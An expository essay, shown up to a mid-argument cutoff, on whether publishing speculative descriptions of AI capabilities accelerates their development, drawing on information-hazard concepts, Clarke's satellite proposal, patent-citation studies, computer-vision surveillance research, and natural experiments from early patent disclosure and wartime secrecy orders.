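# Does openly describing speculative AI capabilities speed up their development?

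## What would it mean for a description to speed up a technology?

Engineers and scientists often describe a technology before anyone can build it. A *speculative description* is a public account of a capability that does not yet exist. It may be one sentence long or include diagrams and calculations. Most speculative descriptions do no harm, and many do good by attracting money and talent or warning people in time. The problem arises when the author would rather nobody built the capability, or at least not soon. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) regularly face this problem, because a warning about a dangerous AI system has to be fairly concrete to persuade anyone, and a concrete warning may also give someone the idea of building the system.

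How much writers should worry about describing a speculative AI capability depends on how much sooner, if at all, the capability arrives because somebody described it. A speedup of three years would be a strong reason to stay silent, while three days would usually be a weak one. The speedup is harder to define than it looks, and nobody can observe it directly.

### How much a description gives away

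Someone could publish more or less detail about an AI system that could negotiate the sale of a house on its own. The minimum is a claim that such a system is possible. A sketch adds a rough account of how it might work: which existing parts to combine, what to train it on, and which step is hard. An enabling design has enough detail for a skilled reader to build the system. The most anyone can publish is the working system itself, released as code or as model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model), which a reader only has to run.

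Speculation usually goes no further than suggesting that a capability is possible or sketching how it might work, because nobody has yet worked out the rest. Working code cannot be speculative, since the capability exists once the code works.

Other writers divide the range differently. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list what AI researchers can release, from basic insights through detailed results, code and datasets to trained networks and easy-to-use tools. They write that less capable people can do little with a paper released without code, but that such a paper often prompts further work that makes the idea easier to apply. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing about biology, distinguish only between conceptual ideas and implementation details. A single announcement can also mix levels of detail. In July 2026, Anthropic reported weaknesses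 that its researchers and AI models had found in cryptographic schemes. It published full papers on two findings and described others only briefly, with details to follow.

The word "enabling" comes from patent law, where a century of disputes has given it a fairly exact meaning. A patent is a right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited number of years. In return, the inventor must publish the invention. The patent document describes the invention and ends with claims, which define exactly what the inventor owns. An examiner checks the claims against the *prior art*, which is everything already public that could show the invention is not new. Teaching notes from the University of Houston Law Center (2008) quote the American statute, which requires a description in "full, clear, concise, and exact terms" that enable anyone skilled in the field to make and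 use the invention.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) explains the test to its examiners in *The Enablement Requirement*. A reader may have to experiment, even in complicated ways, as long as the experimentation is not "undue". To decide whether it is, examiners weigh factors such as how predictable the field is, how skilled its ordinary practitioners are, how much direction the inventor gave and whether there are working examples. The description need not enable a reader to make a polished commercial product.

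A description can be speculative and still be enabling, because American patent law does not require anyone to have built the invention. In *Gould v. Quigg*, a 1987 case, the inventor had applied for a patent on a light amplifier, the central component of a laser, before any such device existed. The court held that this alone was not a reason to reject the application. American patents may even include "prophetic" examples, which are experiments that the applicant predicts but has not run. Freilich (2019) found that at least 17% of the experiments in the biology and chemistry patents she studied were prophetic.

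The level of a description depends on its readers as well as its words. Crawford and colleagues give the example of the smallpox genome, which went online before DNA synthesis was cheap. Few people could have done much with it then, but a skilled reader could do more with the same text now.

### Two arrival dates

*Acceleration* is the date on which a capability would have arrived without the description, minus the date on which it arrives with it:

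$$A = T_{\text{without}} - T_{\text{with}}$$

How much a description speeds up a technology depends on how long the technology would have taken without it. Suppose a design appears in January and the first working version follows 12 months later. If a working version would have taken 14 months without the design, the description saved two months. If it would have taken 12 months anyway, the description saved nothing, and if it would have taken 11, the description delayed the technology by a month.

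We can observe only one of these dates. The other is when the technology would have arrived without the description if everything else had carried on, including the work of people who would have thought of the same thing.

The size of the difference depends on whether a capable reader acts on the description, how much work it saves that reader, and how soon someone else would have had the idea anyway. In the 14-month example, suppose the laboratory that used the design finished in 12 months and would have needed 18 without it. A rival that never saw the design would have finished in 14. The design saved the laboratory six months, but the world got the capability only two months sooner. If the laboratory had only a one-in-ten chance of noticing the design and using it, the expected acceleration at the time of publication was a fifth of a month, or about six days.

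Shevlane and Dafoe use a similar set of factors for a related problem, whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. They ask whether potential attackers can absorb and apply the research, how much of what they need is in it, and whether they would have got the knowledge anyway ("counterfactual possession"). They say the people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, summarises advice based on a concept close to counterfactual possession, "counterfactual rarity", which means how few other people have the information or soon will. An idea is rarer if reaching it takes specialised knowledge, if it is counterintuitive, or if few people have a reason to look for it.

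The Goldilocks point also matters for the definition, because $T$ can refer to different arrivals. The strongest group in a field may gain nothing from a description of something it was already building, while a weaker group gains years. Then the *first* working version arrives on the same date, but the fifth arrives much earlier. Which date matters depends on whether the danger comes from the capability existing at all or from many people having it.

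The effect also depends on how many descriptions one imagines removing. If five groups would each have published the same idea within a few weeks, removing any one publication changes almost nothing, but removing all five might change a great deal. Shevlane and Dafoe think that researchers deciding whether to publish should consider the choice they would want the whole field to make, and should disregard the likelihood that someone else will publish. Their view is about how to decide, and doesn't settle which effect to measure. The effect of one description and the effect of a field-wide habit are both legitimate to measure, and they can differ enormously.

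### Description first, machine second

In October 1945 the magazine *Wireless World* published an article by Arthur C. Clarke, then a Royal Air Force radar officer and later a famous science fiction writer. Clarke proposed placing three space stations about 22,000 miles above the equator to relay radio and television to the whole globe. At that height a satellite takes a day to orbit the Earth, so it appears stationary from the ground. Clarke also gave longitudes for the stations and estimated the power they would need. In August 1964 the satellite Syncom III was launched into this kind of orbit, in time to relay the Tokyo Olympics.

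Clarke's case is still weak evidence of acceleration, and Clarke was among those who thought so. In his foreword to Tedeschi's *Live Via Satellite* (1989), he wrote that if he had not published, someone else would have done so "by 1950 at the very latest". Writers on space flight had been discussing artificial satellites for almost half a century. Clarke had also read a series of stories from 1942 and 1943 by George O. Smith, another radar engineer, about a relay station between Earth and Venus, and he allowed that they might have influenced him unconsciously.

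John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories made the case for communications satellites in a 1954 talk and, by his own account, did not know of Clarke's article at the time. Whalen, in *Communications Satellites*, a history published by NASA, suggests that Pierce may have been the first to assess the technical options and the finances carefully. Whalen judges that Clarke's article "apparently had little lasting effect".

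A description can come before a technology without speeding it up, because both can have a common cause. People tend to describe an idea when the pieces for it are nearly in place, and those same pieces later allow somebody to build it. The description would then come first even if no builder had ever read it. If Clarke's estimate of 1950 was right, his article brought the idea forward by five years at most. It may not have brought the satellite forward at all, because nobody put anything into orbit until 1957, and a reader who met the idea in 1950 would have waited for the same rockets.

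Memory adds another bias, because people retell the predictions that came true. Clarke was writing about a space elevator as early as 1962, as Uri notes in *Arthur C. Clarke*, but nobody has built one.

Clarke's description may still have had some effect. He went on publicising the scheme in books, including a Book-of-the-Month Club edition in 1952, and he believed that by the mid-1950s everyone serious about space travel knew of it, though few knew where it came from. The idea could have reached Pierce from Clarke at second or third hand, but the two dates alone don't establish that it did.

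Researchers who want more evidence than dates look for signs that later work had contact with an earlier description. The most common sign is a citation, a reference in one document to an earlier one. Scientists cite work that they have used or want to discuss, and patents cite earlier patents and papers that bear on whether their claims are new. A *forward citation* is a reference that a later work makes to a given document, and counting these gives a rough idea of how much later work connects to it. An idea that spread through popular books and conversation, as Clarke's may have, would leave few citations. Citations can also overstate influence. According to Discover's *Scientists Are Citing Patents for Things That Don't Actually Exist*, many scientists who cite patents seem not to notice when the patent describes something that nobody has made.

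### Changing the result, or delaying it

A description can change what people build without changing when they build it. In October 1961, Clarke remarked at a panel discussion that the 1964 Olympics would be a good target date for a satellite in the day-long orbit. By his account, the director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory passed the remark on to Vice President Lyndon Johnson, who put it in a speech the next evening. This is an unusually clear path from a suggestion to someone with power. But according to Whalen's chronology, NASA had already awarded the Syncom contract by the middle of 1961, and Clarke had picked up the idea in conversation a few days before the panel. At most, his suggestion gave an existing project a deadline and an audience. In 1945 he had imagined large, crewed stations, but the transistor made small uncrewed satellites possible first, so engineers built those.

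A description can also slow a technology down. Freilich argues that prophetic examples in patents may hinder innovation because they keep others from running the experiments themselves, even after the patent has expired and even if the prediction was wrong. A published prediction can count as prior art, so whoever does the experiments may have little left to patent. But Freilich and Ouellette (2019), in *Science Fiction*, note that patents on untested inventions may also make ideas public earlier and help small firms raise money.

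A bad reputation can also delay a technology. Crawford and colleagues use the term "idea inoculation" for cases in which a poor early version of an idea leads people to dismiss better versions later. In their invented example, a biologist promises a huge advance within two years and turns out to be a fraud, and funders then avoid the whole field. The effect seems plausible, but an invented example is not evidence of how often it happens. These mechanisms do establish that $A$ can be negative, so an estimate of acceleration should allow for values below zero.

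### Information hazards

Much of the discussion of dangerous publications uses terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Acceleration is a separate matter because it concerns when a technology is developed. A description can speed up a harmless technology, and harmful information need not speed up any technology. The definition is also hard to apply to speculation because it covers only true information, and nobody may know whether a speculative idea is right until someone has tried it.

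Four of the hazards Bostrom lists bear on the publication of ideas. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that a bomb is possible can encourage imitators. A *template hazard* comes from an example that others can copy without an explanation, as when a firm imitates the way a competitor organises itself. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to particular ideas or data. Enabling designs and working code mostly pose data hazards, while a statement of possibility or a sketch can pose only an idea hazard, unless it also draws attention.

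An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to a potent possibility, even one that is already public. A person looking for a way to do harm has a vast number of options, and anything that narrows the search helps them. Bostrom's example is a public discussion of defence that keeps returning to attacks with viruses, which may suggest to an adversary that viruses are a promising option. Warnings about AI carry the same risk, because the people who write them try to pick out the most important dangers. Bostrom catalogues the ways information can do harm but does not estimate how common or serious any of them is.

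## Do inventors use what researchers publish?

A publication can speed up an invention only if someone who could build the invention reads the publication or hears about it from a reader. In 1994, Wesley Cohen and colleagues surveyed managers of research units at American manufacturing firms about their sources for a recent project. Ouellette (2012), in *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?*, reports that 61.8% of the managers rated publications as moderately or very important. Informal exchange came next at 51.3%, and patents third at 49.1%. In Japan, patents came first at 85.4%, compared with 64.7% for publications.

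A differently worded survey produced a much lower figure. Adam Jaffe and colleagues asked Americans who had received patents in 1993 what had significantly influenced their inventions. Only about 15% named the technical literature, and about 5% named patents. Ouellette suggests that inventors see their own work as new, so they may find earlier work informative without calling it a significant influence. They had also made these inventions before the web made papers and patents easier to find.

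Neither result shows how much longer the work would have taken without the reading. Surveys also depend on people's memories, and they rarely reach more than a few thousand people. Economists who want to cover whole industries over several decades mostly use citations instead.

### From papers to patents

A patent lists earlier patents and papers on its front page, and the text often mentions more. Software can match these references to a database of papers to map which patents cite which research. The map can also include indirect connections. If a patent cites an older patent that cites a paper, the paper is two steps away from the newer patent.

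Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017), in *The Dual Frontier*, traced citations among 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles, looking for the shortest chain from each patent to an article and from each article to a patent. They could trace 61% of patents back to at least one article, and 80% of articles cited at least once forward to a patent. The chains were typically two to four citations long.

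The 80% counts research connected to a patent by a chain of citations, so it doesn't measure how much science inventors use. If every document cited ten others and none of them overlapped, four steps would reach 10,000 documents. With that many routes, most research will eventually connect to some patent, whether or not anyone learned from it. A direct citation is better evidence of use than a chain of four.

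Even direct links take years to appear. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) uses an estimate of three to four years between a paper and the publication of a patent that cites it, for new and developing fields. American patent applications normally stay unpublished for 18 months after filing, which accounts for part of the delay. The inventor may have filed only about two years after the paper came out, and may have read it at any point before filing.

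### Why distance matters

Patents also cite each other, and economists use these citations to study *spillovers*, the benefits that one group's research gives to others who did not pay for it. In the best-known study, Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993) tested whether knowledge spreads more easily to people nearby.

Inventors in the same industry tend to cluster, so a computer chip patent from Silicon Valley would attract many citations from Silicon Valley even if location made no difference to who learned of it. Jaffe and colleagues took a set of original patents and found the later patents that cited them. To account for clustering, they matched each citing patent with a control patent from the same technical class and about the same date that did not cite the original. They then compared how often the citing patents and the controls came from the same place as the original.

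Suppose 15% of the citing patents come from the original inventor's city, and 10% of the controls do. Clustering would account for the 10%. The extra five percentage points would suggest that being nearby made people more likely to learn of the invention.

The citing patents came from the same country, state and metropolitan area as the cited patents more often than the controls did. The effect was particularly strong for metropolitan areas. Jaffe and colleagues found that it faded "only very slowly". They found no evidence that more basic inventions spread faster than others.

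The result depends on how well the controls are matched. A patent class can be broad, so a control might come from a different specialty with its own geography. When Thompson and Fox-Kean (2005) matched patents on finer technical categories, the evidence of an effect within the United States largely disappeared. But *Knowledge spillovers and patent citations*, a later study that also used finer measures of technical similarity, found the effect again. It followed patents from 1976, 1986, 1996 and 2006 for ten years each, and found that the effect of location had grown since the 1980s.

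If the effect is real, publishing an idea may not be enough to spread it. A published patent is as easy to read in Maine as in California, so if inventors learned mainly by reading, distance should hardly matter, and it should have mattered less once patents went online. Inventors may instead hear about most ideas from colleagues, former employers and people they meet, and look up the documents afterwards. A speculative description might then be public for years before the few people able to act on it heard about it.

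### Citations that nobody read

A patent citation doesn't necessarily reflect anything the inventor learned, because patents cite earlier work for a legal purpose. Lawyers add references to protect the application, and patent examiners add prior art they find themselves. Alcácer and Gittelman (2006), in *Patent Citations as a Measure of Knowledge Flows*, found that examiners had added two-thirds of the citations on the average American patent, and all of the citations on 40% of patents.

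Citations are still useful. From a survey, Adam Jaffe and colleagues estimated that inventors had learned something from roughly half the patents they cited. That is enough to detect a pattern across thousands of patents, but any single citation has only about an even chance of reflecting something the inventor learned.

Inventors also have a legal reason not to read patents. American courts can triple the damages against a company that infringes a patent wilfully, which is hard to do without knowing the patent exists. Companies that learned of a relevant patent used to pay lawyers between $20,000 and $100,000 for an opinion that it was invalid or that they weren't infringing it. Many instead told their researchers not to read patents. In 2007 the main patent appeals court made wilful infringement harder to prove, but the Supreme Court rejected its test in 2016.

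Roin (2005), in *The Disclosure Function of the Patent System (or Lack Thereof)*, argued that many innovators had stopped using patents for research because of this risk. He thought they lost little by doing so, because many patents don't contain enough information to recreate the invention, and the law gives applicants reasons to write obscurely.

Other legal scholars argue that publishing ideas in patents does little to speed up development, because most of those ideas were about to come out anyway. An inventor who can keep a method secret for decades has little reason to patent it, since the patent would reveal the method and then expire. Patents make more sense for inventions that a competitor could work out by taking the product apart, or would soon come up with independently.

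Ouellette considers this the strongest criticism of the idea that patents are justified because they spread knowledge. But taking a product apart takes time and money, and it is often impossible because probably fewer than half of patented products reach the market.

### What researchers say about reading patents

Ouellette disagrees with Roin about whether anyone reads patents. In October 2010 she emailed a survey to 1,078 nanotechnology researchers and analysed 211 replies. About three-quarters of the respondents worked in academic laboratories and only 8% in industry, so they had less reason than most to read patents.

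Even so, 64% had read at least part of somebody else's patent for their research. Of those readers, 70% were looking for technical information, and 60% of that group found something useful. That comes to 64 people, or 30% of all respondents. Ouellette reported in a summary for IPWatchdog (2013) that only three respondents might have been avoiding patents for fear of wilful infringement.

Of the people who had never read a patent, 86% thought that patents contained nothing useful to them. They complained about legal jargon, the lack of peer review and how late the information arrived. Several people who did read patents had found recipes and practical details that the scientific papers left out. A chemist in industry said that patents could stop you from repeating approaches that others had already tried, which is one way that a description could save months of work. An industry researcher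 trusted patents more than papers, saying that academics deliberately leave out essential steps so that rivals can't catch up.

But only 38% of the patent readers thought that a skilled researcher could reproduce the inventions they had read about. The law requires every patent to include an enabling description, meaning one that would let a skilled researcher do this. If readers struggle with documents that have to meet that standard, they are likely to get even less from a speculative sketch.

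Only 20% of the people she contacted answered the survey, and those interested in patents may have been more likely to answer. Nanotechnology may also not be typical of other fields. Ouellette's later survey of several fields, *Who reads patents?* (2017), found that researchers in biotechnology and chemistry turned to patents for technical information more than others did. Few in any field avoided patents for fear of legal liability. Given these surveys, Roin was probably wrong that the law deters most researchers from reading patents, though his complaint about the quality of the information in them is better supported.

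### Computer vision and surveillance

The closest evidence about AI comes from computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. Kalluri and colleagues studied how much of this research ends up in surveillance technology. They collected more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. When they checked these citations by hand, over 99% were genuine, though their method had missed about a fifth of the citations that existed. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2025.

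They define surveillance broadly, as "gathering, extracting, or attending to data connectable to other persons". To see what the documents were about, a team of six read 100 papers and 100 patents line by line. They drew these at random in pairs, each with a paper from 2010 or later and a patent that cited it. When two readers disagreed about a document, they discussed it until they agreed.

| What the technology extracts data about | Papers | Patents |
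|---|---|---|
| Parts of the human body, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole human bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Human spaces, such as homes and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other personal or social information | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified | 9% | 13% |
| Only things unrelated to humans | 1% | 1% |

According to Nature Asia's press release (2025), 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans, which matches the totals of the first four rows. Some of the documents did not make this clear. One paper described its task only as classifying "objects", but the small print in a figure showed that these included people.

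These percentages cover only papers cited in patents, and they may be different for computer vision as a whole. Scimex ignores this in the headline of *Big Brother IS watching you!*, claiming that most computer-vision research is for spying on people.

The team couldn't read all 23,000 patents, so they used the sample to list words that indicated surveillance. They checked each word in ten random patents that contained it, and dropped the word if it often meant something else. They dropped "store", for example, because it usually referred to computer memory. The final list includes "surveillance", "prisoner" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "office", "street", "pedestrian" and "purchase". A patent counted as a surveillance patent if it contained any word on the list.

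This test is so broad that a driverless car that brakes for pedestrians would pass it, and so would a game controlled by hand gestures. Kalluri and colleagues would defend the breadth because they think the mere ability to monitor people can frighten them into censoring themselves. They also believe their counts are too low, since some patents avoid mentioning people. But a reader who takes "surveillance" to mean police cameras and border patrols will get an exaggerated impression from the totals.

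The best-known result is that the number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. In the 1990s, 664 papers had at least one patent citing them, and 50% of these had at least one surveillance patent. In the 2010s the figures were 2,327 and 79%:

$$\frac{0.79 \times 2327}{0.50 \times 664} \approx 5.5$$

The data for each decade cover eight years of the conference. Kalluri and colleagues left out 2018 and 2019 because many of the patents citing those years' papers had not yet appeared.

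Most of the increase comes from patents of any kind citing about three and a half times as many papers, which could happen just because the conference accepted more papers or companies filed more patents. The rise from 50% to 79% looks more like a change in what the research was for, but it could partly result from how papers were counted. A paper counts if *any* of its citing patents contains a listed word, so a paper with more citing patents has more chances to qualify. Just under half of all the patents in the study contained such a word. If those patents were spread randomly among the papers, a paper with one citing patent would qualify about 48% of the time, and a paper with three about 86%. The share would therefore go up if later papers simply had more citing patents each.

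Paper titles provide some separate evidence that the research did change. Words such as "shape", "edge" and "surfaces" were more common in titles from the 1990s, while "semantic", "action" and "person" were more common in the 2010s. This fits a real shift towards analysing people, though it can't confirm the size of the increase.

### Use without acceleration

The 2023 version of the study describes papers as "used in surveillance patents". The *Nature* version, as quoted in The Week's *5-fold surge in research linked to surveillance-enabling patents study finds* (2025), describes them as "linked to downstream surveillance-enabling patents", which is more accurate because many of the citations come from lawyers and examiners. But with thousands of papers and more than 11,000 surveillance patents, at least some of the links very likely reflect real use. Published AI research seems to reach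 people who want to apply it, including for purposes that many of the public dislike.

The study was not designed to test whether publication made surveillance technology arrive sooner. Cameras and computing became far cheaper between the 1990s and the 2010s, and police forces and advertisers had plenty of reasons to want automated image analysis. Cheaper equipment and this demand would have produced more papers and more patents even if no inventor had read the papers. To estimate the acceleration, researchers would need to know how long the same companies would have taken without the papers, and there is no comparison group of similar techniques that stayed unpublished. Economists have come closer to such an estimate by studying laws that made patents public earlier or kept them secret.

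Some of the links may involve no transfer of knowledge. Large technology companies are among the biggest producers of computer-vision papers, and they also file patents. When a company's patent cites a paper by its own researchers, the company would have had the idea even if it hadn't published the paper.

The papers are also a poor proxy for speculation. A typical computer-vision paper presents a working method with test results, so it is closer to an enabling description than to a suggestion that something might be possible. Inventors could use such papers heavily and still get nothing from a forum post about what AI might do in five years.

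### The parts of AI that leave no citations

Citations are even less informative about the most advanced AI systems, partly because patents are published late. An application filed in December 2026 will normally stay unpublished until the middle of 2028, so patents can show little about how companies are using research from the past year or two. In the computer-vision data, more than 200 of the papers published each year from the early 2000s were later cited in a patent. That number fell by nearly half for papers from 2018, only because four years had not been long enough for the citing patents to appear.

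Secrecy is a bigger problem, because AI laboratories keep much of their most valuable work to themselves, and a method that a company neither patents nor publishes leaves no public record to trace. *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that the published literature leaves out classified work and unpublished industry research. Publication counts are still useful for following the growth of a field, as the paper also notes, but they are much less useful for finding out where a laboratory got an idea.

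The influence of speculative descriptions is especially likely to be missing from patent citations. Patents rarely cite forum posts or fictional scenarios about future AI. Even when one does, the usual software may not detect the citation. Kalluri and colleagues matched citations against a database of academic papers, which would not include most forum posts. Other uses never lead to a patent. Suppose an engineer reads a scenario online, tries the idea at work and finds that it helps. The company uses the method without filing a patent, and the engineer may forget where the idea came from. A lack of patent citations therefore doesn't show that a speculative description had no influence.

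## What happens to invention when disclosure comes sooner or is forbidden?

Before late 2000, the US patent office kept applications secret until it granted a patent, and it never published those that failed. The American Inventors Protection Act changed this for applications filed on or after 29 November 2000. The office now publishes most of them 18 months after filing, whether or not it has reached a decision. Applicants can still choose secrecy until grant if they give up patent protection abroad, but few do. Before the law passed, 26 Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate to oppose early publication, which they thought would harm inventors.

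Economists could treat the law as a *natural experiment*, an outside event that affects some cases and not others, allowing a causal comparison. Inventions filed in December 2000 were presumably much like those filed that October, but they became public sooner. If early publication helps other people, the December inventions should lead to more *follow-on inventions* (inventions that build on earlier ones), or lead to them sooner.

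### Twin patents

The dot-com crash began in the same year and may have changed what companies were inventing, so a simple before-and-after comparison could confuse its effects with the law's. To address this, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, studied 316,563 American patents, filed between 1998 and 2003, that had a European "twin" covering the same invention. The European Patent Office had published applications at 18 months since 1977, so the new law changed the publication date of only the American twin.

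They took the change in citations to the American patents after the law and subtracted the change for the European twins:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{US}_{\text{after}} - \text{US}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{Europe}_{\text{after}} - \text{Europe}_{\text{before}})$$

If the inventions were simply better after 2000, or their fields busier, both twins should have gained and the difference should cancel out.

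Citations to the American patents rose relative to their twins by 14.7% over the ten years after publication and by 5.7% over five years, but fell by 1.7% over three years. The fall probably comes from a change in when counting started. Before the law it started at grant, when a patent tends to get a burst of attention, and afterwards it started at the earlier publication date. The time from filing until other inventors' first few citations fell by 25% to 29%. Companies' citations of their own patents, which shouldn't depend on publication, showed no consistent change.

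Research spending seems to have risen as well. The law sped up publication most in fields where the patent office was slow, because those patents had previously stayed secret the longest. Hegde and colleagues estimate that companies in such fields raised their research spending by about 4% for roughly every 16 months that publication came sooner.

### From percentages to months

A 25% shorter delay is hard to picture, but the paper also gives the average delay. In the twin sample, the first citation came 36.8 months after filing:

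$$36.8 \times 0.25 \approx 9 \text{ months}$$

This illustration is probably generous. The 25% is a difference in logarithms, which converts exactly to 22%, or about eight months. A calculation with logarithms also gives equal weight to cutting a delay from four months to two and cutting one from 40 months to 20, so the average delay need not fall by the same percentage. The simple averages for all American patents fell much less. The first citation came after 30 to 33 months before the law and after 27 to 29 months afterwards, only three or four months sooner.

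The new law let patents collect visible citations before they were granted, which the old law did not, so some of the gain is nearly automatic. Baruffaldi and Simeth (2020), in *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, point out that these early citations might appear even if nobody had learned anything more. In their most cautious count, they therefore included only citations from patents filed after the cited patent's grant. They compared inventions filed up to a year before the law took effect with those filed up to a year after, and looked for a jump in citations on the day it took effect. Publishing a year earlier raised citations by 11% on the cautious count, and by 19% when they counted from first disclosure. The jump remained when they narrowed the comparison to a month on either side.

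To work out how much follow-on inventors gained from each month of earlier publication, we also need to know how far the law moved the publication date. Hegde and colleagues put it at about two years. But they also report that patents took an average of 31 months from filing to grant in the three years before the law, so publishing at 18 months would move the date by only 13 months. Baruffaldi and Simeth measured nearly the same change, 1.13 years. If publishing 13 months earlier brought the first citation forward by three to nine months, then each month of earlier publication brought it forward by roughly a quarter to two-thirds of a month. This range is rough because the figures come from different samples. But it suggests that follow-on work moves by less than the publication date does, presumably because some follow-on inventors hear of the invention in other ways or don't need it.

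### Public but hard to find

Publishing a second copy at the American patent office raised citations, which is odd because the European twin of each invention was already public at 18 months. 85% of the European applications were in English, so an American engineer could have read about the invention just as early before the law as after it.

Hegde and colleagues think that inventors mostly search their own country's patents, and tested this in several ways. When the foreign twin was Japanese, and so hard for most Americans to read, the law cut the delay to the first citation by 37%, compared with 20% for European twins in the same analysis. They also looked at inventions filed under an international treaty, which go into a central database that passes them on to national offices. These were already fairly easy to find, and the law shortened their delay less than half as much as for other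 inventions.

Another possible explanation is how patent examiners choose citations. Baruffaldi and Simeth found that when an inventor had also filed abroad, the law raised citations from the US patent office but not from other offices. They suggest that examiners may just prefer to cite documents from their own office. Hegde and colleagues partly answer this. In their data, European patents also cited the American twins more after the law, by 4.8% over ten years, compared with 13.3% for American patents. If examiners had merely switched from citing one twin to citing the other, the European twins would have lost citations, but they didn't. Still, examiners' habits could easily account for some of the 14.7% increase.

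Studies that don't rely on the twins also find that access matters. Before the web, people who wanted to read the full range of American patents had to go to the patent office in Washington or to one of a few designated libraries. There were 20 of these libraries in 1975, when the office began adding more, and by 1997 every state had one. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) compared the area around each new patent library with areas around similar libraries that held other government documents but no patent collection.

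Patenting within 15 miles of the new libraries rose by 8% to 20%. The preferred estimate is 18%, or about three extra patents a year for every 100,000 people. The effect was much weaker more than 50 miles away. Most of the increase came from patents containing words that were new to the area but not to American patents in general, so local inventors were probably picking up ideas from elsewhere. Libraries had to apply to join, and librarians who expected a local boom might have been more likely to apply. But patenting had been similar in the two groups of areas until the libraries opened, so for this to explain the increase, librarians would have had to predict the year the boom would start. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a think tank, the same economists add that libraries opened after patents became searchable online had no effect, as one would expect if the earlier libraries had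 worked by giving people access to patents.

Scientific papers show a similar pattern. In 2008 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began requiring the papers it funded to be free online. The share of these papers that were free to read rose by 50 percentage points. Bryan and Ozcan (2021), in *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Invention*, searched the text of patents for references to these papers and found that patents cited them 12% to 27% more often after 2008. They found no change for research without NIH funding, or for funded papers in journals that the rule didn't affect. Academics didn't cite the papers more either, perhaps because most of them could already read the journals through their universities and so had less to gain than companies did.

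All of these studies need a good comparison group. Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, created one with a randomised experiment. As Zastrow (2017) reported in *Nature*, they paid PhD students to write 43 articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't yet cover. In January 2015 they put a randomly chosen half of the articles online and kept the other half back. Ideas from the published articles were then used more in scientific papers than ideas from the unpublished ones. Because the choice was random, the difference can't be explained by those topics already being on the rise. But the experiment measured the use of ideas in papers, not whether anyone built anything with them, and it covered only a few dozen topics in one science.

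An encyclopedia article contains no new science, and the patent libraries held only copies of documents that anyone could already read in Washington. So bringing an existing idea to a larger audience may change what people work on, as Bostrom's attention hazards require.

### Less repeated work

People can also learn what not to work on by reading about an invention. Hegde and colleagues compared each patent with patents filed in the same field 19 to 36 months later. By then, most people could read about the earlier invention under the new law, but often could not under the old one. They measured similarity by how much the patents' detailed technical categories overlapped.

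Moderately related patents became more alike after the law, with similarity rising by 12% at the middle of the range. Among near-duplicates, the closest 5% or so, similarity fell by 2.1%. Both changes make sense if inventors were borrowing from related patents while avoiding what others had already claimed. The fall is small, though, and it did not appear when similarity was measured by the patents' wording instead of their categories.

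Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Early disclosure law reduces duplication in the US and European patent systems*, used a more direct measure. They counted how often examiners cited each patent as grounds for rejecting someone else's claim as old or obvious. If publishing an invention sooner stops people from unknowingly repeating it, patents filed after the law should be grounds for fewer rejections.

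Patents filed in the month after the law took effect blocked between about 10% and 13% fewer American claims than those filed in the month before. Across three methods, using American and European records, the reduction ranged from 2.9% to 14.3%. Patents whose owners had opted for secrecy showed no such reduction once Lück and colleagues matched them with similar patents from before the law.

The reduction was largest in computers and communications and smaller in chemistry and drugs, but the patent libraries had their strongest effect in chemistry. This may be because a chemist can learn from a patent how to make a compound, while a software company may mostly learn that someone else got there first. That is a guess, but if it is right, a patent can be useful even when it describes the invention poorly.

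Fewer blocked claims don't necessarily mean less duplicated research. A company that discovers a rival's application might do the same research as before and just write its claims more carefully. Lück and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. In that case, earlier disclosure would mostly save lawyers' and examiners' time. Even if researchers avoid repeating each other's work, the field moves faster only if they use the time saved for something else useful.

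### Secrecy in wartime

The United States forbade disclosure of many inventions during the Second World War. In July 1940, Congress let the patent office keep an invention secret for as long as publishing it might endanger the country's defence. The inventor could not receive a patent during that time, and risked up to two years in prison for telling anyone about the invention without permission. The office issued more than 11,000 of these secrecy orders, on roughly one application in 25, covering subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 it cancelled nearly all of those still in force, leaving fewer than 800, most of them on nuclear energy.

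Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, identified about three-quarters of the secret patent applications from wartime records. He left out those from the atomic bomb project, which mostly stayed secret after 1945. He couldn't simply compare secret inventions with public ones because officials had chosen the important ones for secrecy. Patents with secrecy orders eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year.

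Instead, he compared long secrecy with short secrecy. Most orders ended at about the same time, so an invention filed in 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, and one filed in spring 1945 for only a few months. For each year, he measured the gap in later citations between secret patents and public ones of the same type. If secrecy held back follow-on invention, secret patents from early in the war should have received fewer citations, relative to public ones, than those from the end of it.

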